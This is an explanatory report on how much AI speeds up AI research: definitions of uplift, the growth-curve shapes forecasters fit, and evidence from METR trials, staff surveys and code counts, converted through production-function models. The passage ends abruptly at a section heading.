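# The shape of AI-driven research speed-up, and whether it can be extrapolated

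## What research speed-up means and why forecasters want a curve for it

AI research speed-up is how much faster artificial intelligence research goes when AI systems do part of the work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their current language models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next ones. Researchers express the gain as uplift, which is output or speed with AI assistance divided by output or speed without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, and 2x means that it doubles output or speed. Some forecasters collect uplift figures over time, fit a curve to them and extend it to estimate when AI could do the research without people.

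*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop for AI company staff, academics and officials, traces the idea of machines that improve machines to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Measurements are much more recent. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's uncertainty range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

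Forecasters reacted at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over even the world's best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts start from a present speed-up and depend on an assumption about how it will grow.

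### How AI research is done, and where AI helps

Most improvements to a model begin as an idea, such as a new training method or a better way to filter data. Someone writes the code to try it, runs an experiment on a small model and reads the results. If the results are good, the company uses the idea in a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the next model.

Toner and colleagues divide this labour into two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and the simulated environments in which models train. AI has helped most with engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, and an employee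 of an AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. Models also grade other models' output on a massive scale, for instance to filter training data. AI has helped less with scientific judgement. Kwa (2026) quotes Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, which placed the acceleration in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

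An experiment takes time to run however quickly someone writes the code for it. In the interviews behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named this running time as the main limit on faster progress, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, caution against overstating this limit. They imagine a laboratory with the same total computing power as today's but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects that laboratory to discover much less, they argue, should also expect many fast automated researchers to discover more. These points can both be true because research depends on both labour and computing power, and the disagreement is about how much each matters.

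### Four notions of uplift

In its April 2026 documentation for the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity uplift at about 4x, but it published almost nothing about the survey behind the number. Ryan Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* by distinguishing four possible meanings of such a number.

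Serial labour acceleration is the value of X at which a company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but staff who work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, except that the company without AI has X times as many staff instead of faster ones, and the new staff have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the existing staff. Acceleration of current work is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The share of work done by AI is a percentage, for example of lines of code.

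A hypothetical team illustrates how much these can differ. Four researchers each work 40 hours in a week, for a total of 160 hours. They spend 80 hours coding with AI and 80 hours on everything else, where AI gives them no help. AI writes 90% of the lines. Writing all of the code by hand would have taken them 400 hours. But much of it consists of dashboards and extra analyses that they would never have written by hand, and the part that advanced their research would have taken only 160 hours by hand.

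| Notion | Calculation for the invented team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | lines written by AI ÷ all lines | 90% |
| Acceleration of current work | (400 + 80) ÷ 160 hours | 3x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 9 people ÷ 4 people | 2.25x |
| Serial labour acceleration | (160 + 80) ÷ 160 hours | 1.5x |

The parallel figure depends on how well work divides among people. Six people would match the team's useful output if the work divided perfectly, but newcomers have to coordinate, and some steps cannot start until others finish. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mentions a rule of thumb that the serial multiplier on coding in the group's model is roughly the square root of the parallel one. If the same rule holds for this team, 1.5x in speed is equivalent to 2.25x in staff, or nine people.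 A claim of "2x" is therefore much stronger if it refers to speed rather than headcount.

Most of the gap between 3x and 1.5x comes from code that the team would not otherwise have written. Epoch AI, a research institute, had the same problem when it estimated how long people would have needed to produce the contributions to a software repository. It treats the implied uplift as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. For the same reason, METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in its survey, and defines value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

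Each notion can also apply to a larger or smaller part of the job. Coding uplift covers only software engineering. Researcher uplift covers everything a researcher does and, unless a writer says otherwise, means the serial kind. When Anthropic's survey result was 4x, Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research post, with low confidence, that serial uplift was about 1.55x for all activities and 1.75x for research engineering. A forecaster who plotted the 4x and the 1.55x on one curve would be mixing different scales.

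### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers a given number of times faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Researcher uplift describes only the labour. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI assistance makes overall AI progress.

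Greenblatt estimates that 4x serial labour acceleration would make AI progress only about 1.75x faster, because computing power for experiments would not also quadruple and because some progress comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's policy threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is based on the pace of progress. Cotra explains that the company would have to see or expect progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI would have to be a plausible cause. Since other causes may also contribute, a doubled pace may not mean a 2x progress multiplier. A forecaster first has to subtract the effect of more computing power, more staff or a lucky discovery. In older forecasts, the AI Futures Project used "progress multiplier" for the speed-up of software research alone, which it now calls "AI software R&D uplift".

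Forecasters also need a scale for capability to measure how fast progress is. Many use effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) multiplied by software efficiency. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, and its improved methods need only half as much computation for the same performance, its effective compute has risen eightfold. The scale combines gains from better methods and more computation into one number, but forecasters have to decide what counts as the same performance.

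Time horizon measures what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Many of these forecasts target a milestone called the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if forced to give up either AI for coding or all its human software engineers, would give up the engineers. Its 2025 model uses a more exact definition, under which the AIs, placed in a present-day company and given 5% of its computing power, must be as productive on their own as the human coders would be without any AI.

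### Four shapes of growth

A forecaster has to choose the shape of a curve before extending a series of measurements. In the formulas below, *y* is the measured quantity, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants.

- Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: *y* = *a* + *bt*.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time *d* stays fixed: *y* = *a* · 2^(*t*/*d*).
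- In faster-than-exponential, or superexponential, growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple case is *y* = *a*/(*T* − *t*), which goes to infinity at the date *T*.
- Logistic growth starts out almost exponential, passes a midpoint *m* and levels off below a ceiling *K*: *y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Two measurements are not enough to distinguish these four formulas, because all four can pass exactly through both points. Suppose a quantity is 1 today and 2 in six months. Three years from today, the straight line reaches 7, the exponential reaches 64, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 reaches about 9.4. The superexponential formula above goes to infinity after one year. More measurements narrow the choice, but logistic and superexponential curves both look roughly exponential in their early stretches, and a forecaster at the start of a trend has only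 that early data.

### Why forecasters turned from time horizon to uplift

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a level representing the Automated Coder. Both that level and the shape of the trend caused problems.

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asked whether one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. A 100-year horizon is hard to interpret because no person spends that long on a single coding task. Horizons also get harder to measure as models improve, because METR must build longer tasks and pay skilled people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons, and that nobody could then tell a steady exponential from a curve that was turning sharply upward.

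Kokotajlo prefers the upward-bending curve for a theoretical reason. If a model's time horizon is the task length beyond which an employer does better to hire a person, then an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Critics can reply that this follows only from one definition of the horizon, and Kokotajlo accepts that anyone who insists on an exponential could adopt another. The argument also doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend or how sharply.

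The forecast dates depend heavily on the shape of the trend. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other settings, his model's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential version gave 2030. Thomas Kwa reports an even wider spread in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing the single parameter that controls how the trend curves could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges.

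Kokotajlo had already called coding uplift "a much better trend to extrapolate, if only we had the data", and wished for a good study of it every six months. Its advantage is that it measures the speed-up directly. People can describe a company in which AI makes every engineer ten times as fast, and argue about whether it still needs those engineers. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from coding uplift. It extrapolates uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, and assumes that this part doubles at a roughly steady rate. Its members expect this trend, like the time-horizon trend, to bend upward somewhat, but think the bend affects the forecast date far less.

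Uplift has a clearer meaning than a very long time horizon, but there are far fewer good measurements of it, and informed people can misjudge even its near future. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, but METR's estimate for that year was near 2x. Fitting a smooth curve to these numbers and extending it therefore needs justification.

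More data may not be enough to answer that. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe saw several ways automation could unfold. AI might take over a growing share of research and lift productivity 10x, then 100x, then further. The same process might fizzle out because each advance yields too little to drive the next. Progress might stay limited by the work that AI cannot do, as under Amdahl's law, which says that the unaccelerated part of a job limits the speed-up of the whole. Or people might keep finding that research needs new kinds of contribution from them. Rising uplift in the early years fits all of these, and the participants could explain away awkward evidence. Those who expected slow progress could treat models' trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a sign of a real bottleneck, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone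 would soon fix.

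## Collecting the data: experiments, staff surveys and counts of code

Published figures on uplift come from experiments that time people with and without AI, surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, and counts of the code people produce. Experiments usually report the change in the time a task takes, while surveys may report a percentage gain in productivity. For a change in time, uplift is the old time divided by the new time, so a task that takes 20% less time gives 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25x. For a gain in productivity, uplift is 1 plus the gain, so a 100% gain is 2x.

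### Timing people with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

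Tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) when developers could use AI, an uplift of 0.84x. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

Earlier trials had found large gains, but on artificial tasks. In one, people wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears often in a model's training data. Studies of real work had counted lines of code or finished changes, but those counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or developers split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by having developers describe each real task before the coin flip and measuring the time they needed to finish it.

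But the trial covered an unusual group. On average the developers had worked for five years on projects with more than a million lines of code and strict quality standards, so they already knew much of what an AI tool could have told them. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several specific to this setting. They don't claim that AI slowed other programmers down. Researchers at an AI company, who often write new code for a single experiment, may have gained more from the same tools.

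METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22x, and new recruits took 4% less, or 1.04x. Converted to uplift, the confidence intervals run from 0.92x to 1.61x for returning developers and from 0.92x to 1.18x for new recruits, so neither result rules out that AI gave no help.

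METR believes these figures are too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers did not want to give up AI for half of their work, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

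Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide much of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes eight of them 1.1 times as fast and the other two ten times as fast. With AI, all ten take about 7.5 hours instead of ten, an uplift of 1.34x. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures 1.1x.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some developers used AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files and running tests. Those who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to report the time they spent on a single task. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

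*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It uses values deliberately chosen to favour a high speed-up, and estimates a speed-up of 20%. The correction still starts from the developers who agreed to take part, so it cannot show how much faster the others had become.

This bias changes over time, which is the larger problem for anyone fitting a curve. As AI helps more, more developers refuse to work without it, and the trial misses more of the gain. A series of such trials would therefore tend to understate how fast the gain grows. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and a design that assigns each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It expects that last design to make developers' refusals more of a problem.

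### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI to answer a question. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about the value of their work in three ways. One question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The answer to the third was a fraction of value, and METR designed the question so that the reciprocal should roughly match the answer in months.

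The median answers to these three questions were between 1.4x and 2x. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3x. METR had expected the answer about speed to be higher, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Two other comparisons cast some doubt on how precisely people can answer. The question about months is close to serial uplift and the question about copies is close to parallel uplift, so the copies question should produce higher numbers, but the responses did not clearly show that. Answers to the months and fraction questions should have agreed, but they differed noticeably. Respondents may have turned a general sense that AI helps a lot into a number without distinguishing between the definitions.

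METR also asked the same respondents about other years. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. METR collected all three answers at once, so they don't track how responses changed over time. The recalled 1.3x is close to what developers in METR's first trial had forecast, which was a 24% cut in time, or an uplift of about 1.32x. But the measured uplift in that trial was 0.84x. The groups are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may remember what they believed about AI in 2025 better than how it affected their work.

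METR has further reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overreacted to it or do different work. The sample is also unrepresentative. METR recruited through GitHub, conference directories, social media and personal networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

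Anthropic's surveys are closer to the population that forecasters care about. In its 2025 staff survey, which METR says had 132 respondents, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%, or 1.5x. Anthropic describes this gain as two to three times that of a year earlier, which would put the earlier gain at roughly 17% to 25%. But the earlier figure again relies on memory, since the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked staff to estimate their AI use "12 months ago" and offered bands as wide as 0 to 20% of their work.

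Anthropic then began to include uplift surveys in its system cards, which are its reports on tests of new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it asked 18 technical staff to spend more than two hours trying the model on their own research and engineering tasks. It recruited them mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2x. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so neither figure describes the whole company.

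The survey was part of a safety test for AI R&D-4, Anthropic's label for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would treat the survey as evidence that Opus 4.5 lacked this ability if the median uplift was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher. None of the 18 participants believed that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

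Anthropic repeated the exercise with 16 people for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter, quotes estimates from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As multiples, these are 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x and a median of 2x. The mean was lower than for the older Opus 4.5, and the median was the same.

With so few people, the mean depends heavily on the most enthusiastic respondents. If one person answered 700%, the mean gain among the other 15 would be about 115%. The difference between 3.2x and 2.52x may therefore come from one or two people. Extreme answers affect the median less, but a median of 2x in both surveys could also reflect a preference for round numbers.

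The next figure, a 4x survey result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was much higher. Greenblatt had criticized it as unexplained, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published later, supplies some of the missing details. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model as without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower" but found a large gain plausible.

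Asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway should exclude some of the extra work that inflates such answers, but not the unnecessary charts and analyses that people add to those projects. METR guesses that employees in Anthropic's surveys report the speed-up on their current work, which tends to exceed the gain in value. It describes the March survey as a Slack poll, whereas the Opus 4.5 participants had tested the model for over two hours and taken notes.

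Median uplift doubled from 2x with Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos, but comparing the Opus 4.6 mean of 2.52x with the Mythos median would show a rise of only 59%. Even the comparison of medians is between a small group and a poll eight times as large, conducted a few weeks apart. Some of the increase may come from the stronger model and some from the change in who answered and how.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the definitions and have thought about them than a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers and productivity specialists, who can compare many people's work. Either approach might produce more careful answers, but a company could also end up selecting people who share an opinion. METR hopes to survey the same respondents again in later years, which would replace recollections with answers given at the time and test their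 forecast of 2.5x for 2027.

### Counting what people produce

Counts of code do not depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic counts the lines of code each contributor merges, or adds to the company's shared code. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

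One reason is that AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and they added more lines with it (95% confidence interval: 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the 8x rise to about 4.4x. He doubts that verbosity explains most of the later growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when the count was at 2.5x, and later models did not seem much wordier. But he concedes that code may become more bloated when people no longer have time to read it.

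Even compact code may contribute little to research. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says nobody would have done this work without AI, so it can't be counted as four years saved.

The number of contributors also affects the result. Kwa notes that Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who have written any in the past twelve months. The average falls if sales staff start writing small programs, and rises if occasional contributors stop. He thinks a large distortion is unlikely.

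Anthropic also reports the share of merged code that Claude wrote, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share has less than 20 percentage points left to rise, so its growth must slow, and that slowdown would not show that uplift had stopped rising. Lines per contributor could keep rising even after AI wrote all the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another company, a mid-sized software firm, comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024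 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with enough data, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x.

AI may not have caused all of that, because other things changed at the firm in the same months. He and colleagues therefore measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed at that time. Their preferred estimate is 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026, and a less strict version gives 1.72x. Two other methods, which use only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison group, put the average effect of adoption at about 1.14x and 1.18x. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Still, even with complete records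 from one firm, the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis.

People given a target may improve the number without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not appear to be splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. However, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews spread from 19% to 84%. The firm did not undo changes more often, but He and colleagues could not measure whether the code had become harder to maintain.

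The study also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code that the firm had created since 2022. The rise in older parts was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference, but the pattern fits the finding in METR's first trial that AI did not help developers in large, mature projects.

People who fit curves to uplift usually attribute its rise to better models, but the firm's data don't clearly support this. Output rose as developers gained experience with the tools, and He and colleagues could not separate this from the release of new models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per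 developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7x. If much of the gain came from practice and a larger budget, it may slow once everyone has learned the tools, even if models keep improving.

Another way to use records is to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) did this for seven METR technical staff in January 2026, using records of their Claude Code sessions. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks where they used the agent. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because they leave out work done without the agent.

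Epoch AI adapted the method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and spread those hours over the days on which the contributor had worked on the change. It then looked for days with more work than anyone could do by hand. Among 41 core contributors, 8.2% of working days between April and mid-June 2026 contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with 2.0% in the same quarter of 2025.

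The starting point for that fourfold rise is weak, because 2.0% of the 101 working days in the 2025 quarter is only two days. The share then stayed near 1% for the rest of the year and reached 5.1% of 913 days in the first quarter of 2026. The recent increase is therefore much better supported than the comparison with spring 2025. The size of the share is less certain than its direction, because on a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The study also doesn't provide an average uplift, since it counts only unusually productive days. Work on the other nine-tenths of days could have become somewhat faster or not changed at all.

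### How many points can share a curve

The table lists the figures by the date they refer to. For the counts of lines and pull requests, 1x means no change from the earlier level.

| Date | Source | People | Quantity | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Jun 2025 | Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | Coding speed, timed | 0.84x | Experts on mature code |
| Mar 2025 | METR, survey | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.3x (median) | Recalled a year later |
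| 2025 | Anthropic | 132 staff | Productivity | 1.5x | Self-report |
| From Aug 2025 | METR, second trial | 10 returning and 47 new developers | Coding speed, timed | 1.22x and 1.04x | Keen AI users stayed away |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Kwa, on Anthropic | Active contributors | Lines merged per person | 2.5x | Longer or less useful code |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 18 staff | Productivity | 2x (median), 3.2x (mean) | Mostly heavy users |
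| Jan 2026 | METR, transcripts | 7 staff | Time saved on tasks with AI | 1.5x to 13x | Upper bound |
| Feb 2026 | The Memo, on Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity | 2x (median), 2.52x (mean) | Very small sample |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Kwa, on Anthropic | Active contributors | Lines merged per person | 5.8x | Longer or less useful code |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output | about 4x (median) | Quick poll, self-report |
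| Mar 2026 | METR, survey | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 2x (median) | Self-selected sample |
| Apr 2026 | He and colleagues | 564 developers | Pull requests | 2.09x raw, 1.46x preferred | Developers chose when to adopt AI |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Active contributors | Lines merged per person | 8x | Longer or less useful code |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Epoch AI | 41 contributors | Days with over 24 hours of work | 8.2% of days | AI judges, no average |

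Most of these rows cannot be plotted on one curve, because they cover different people and different quantities. The two METR trials nearly can, since they used almost the same design and included some of the same developers. But their estimates, 0.84x and then 1.22x, are only two points, and the second has a wide interval and a known downward bias. METR's survey also provides two points, 1.3x and 2x, from the same people answering the same question, but they gave one of them from memory.

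Anthropic's line count is the most consistent series, with three quarterly values and a flat baseline, but it measures output, and its growth is uneven. The count grew by a factor of 2.3 from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but by only 1.4 in the next quarter. Kwa notes that the last value may cover only about half of its quarter, so the apparent slowdown could shrink with complete data. Three values are too few to show whether the slowdown is noise or the start of a bend in the curve.

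The longest series of self-reported uplift at a leading AI company is the three medians in Anthropic's model evaluations: 2x, 2x and 4x. They span about four months, and only the first two come from similar surveys, so only those two are strictly comparable. None of the sources measured serial researcher uplift across a whole company twice. A longer curve would require converting different measures to the same scale and combining them.

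## Converting one measure of speed-up into another

Anthropic's longest published series counts lines of code, but forecasters want to know how much faster its researchers work and how much faster its AI improves. They have to estimate researcher uplift from the amount of code, then estimate the pace of AI progress from that uplift. Both conversions depend on how much an increase in one input can make up for another staying fixed.

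### From code to research

In a July 2026 note, Kwa works out what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code implies about serial researcher uplift. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He also warns that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

He uses a production function, which is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The inputs here are code and everything else a researcher contributes, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest version is Cobb-Douglas:

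*Y* = *C*^*b* · *N*^(1 − *b*)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else, and *b* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves everything else unchanged, researcher uplift is:

*U* = *M*^*b*

With *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. This figure covers only AI's help with code.

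Kwa is quite unsure of the value of *b*. He asked people what seemed reasonable, took roughly the median answer and kept it fixed for simplicity. The result depends heavily on this value. The same formula gives 2x if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4x if they spent two thirds.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular answer to how well code can replace other work. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this, and Cobb-Douglas sets it to 1. Below 1, code and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. The CES formula allows any value:

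*U* = [*b* · *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here *g* is coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the amount of code written per hour of coding. It can differ from *M*, because researchers may spend more or less of their time on code once it becomes faster to write. If they divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1). With *M* known, the two equations give both *g* and *U* for any chosen σ. These are some of Kwa's results for *M* = 8:

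| σ | Coding uplift *g* | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, coding uplift changes by a factor of almost five, but researcher uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x. When σ is 0.5, researchers soon have more code than they can use, so they cut their coding time from half the week to about a sixth. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must write it 23 times as fast, but each extra piece of code adds little to their research. When σ is 2, code can replace much of their other work, so they spend most of the week on it. They then need only a 4.8x speed-up, and the extra code adds more to their research. METR's interactive chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ,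 assuming ~8× code output*, shows these two effects nearly cancelling as readers change σ.

They cancel only when *M* is near a particular value. Kwa calculates that moving σ slightly away from 1 changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about:

*b*(1 − *b*) · [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] · (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39, and is only 0.08 at *M* = 8. Anthropic's count happened to be close to e² when he did the calculation.

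A forecaster who wants a curve also has to convert the earlier and later counts, and the lucky result does not hold for those. The next table applies the same formulas to Anthropic's three quarterly values and to a hypothetical future count of 64x.

| Code output *M* | *U* if σ = 0.5 | *U* if σ = 1 | *U* if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Oct–Dec 2025) | 1.72x | 1.58x | 1.45x |
| 5.8x (Jan–Mar 2026) | 2.48x | 2.41x | 2.34x |
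| 8x (Apr–Jun 2026) | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |
| 64x (imaginary) | 3.8x | 8x | 17x |

The estimate for mid-2026 hardly depends on σ, but the growth rate does. Over the two quarters, researcher uplift minus one rises 2.4-fold if σ is 0.5 (doubling about every five months) and 4.2-fold if σ is 2 (doubling about every three). When code output reaches 64x, the conversion gives a researcher uplift anywhere from 4x to 17x.

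Coding uplift would be a worse starting point than code output. If a forecaster knew that AI made coding eight times as fast per hour, but not how much code people wrote, the CES formula would give a researcher uplift of 2.2x at σ = 0.5 and 4.5x at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output, which also reflects how much time people chose to spend on code.

The eightfold rise means that σ cannot be zero. If it were, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only the half of their time that they used to spend on it, so they could at most double both. Kwa also finds it implausible that researchers code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time on code, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

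This inference assumes that researchers spend their time well. Someone confident that thinking and experiments are a strict bottleneck can accept the eightfold rise and conclude instead that people at Anthropic write a lot of code that does not help their research. Data on how they divide their time would narrow the range for σ, but would not show whether the code was worth writing.

### How much the extra code is worth

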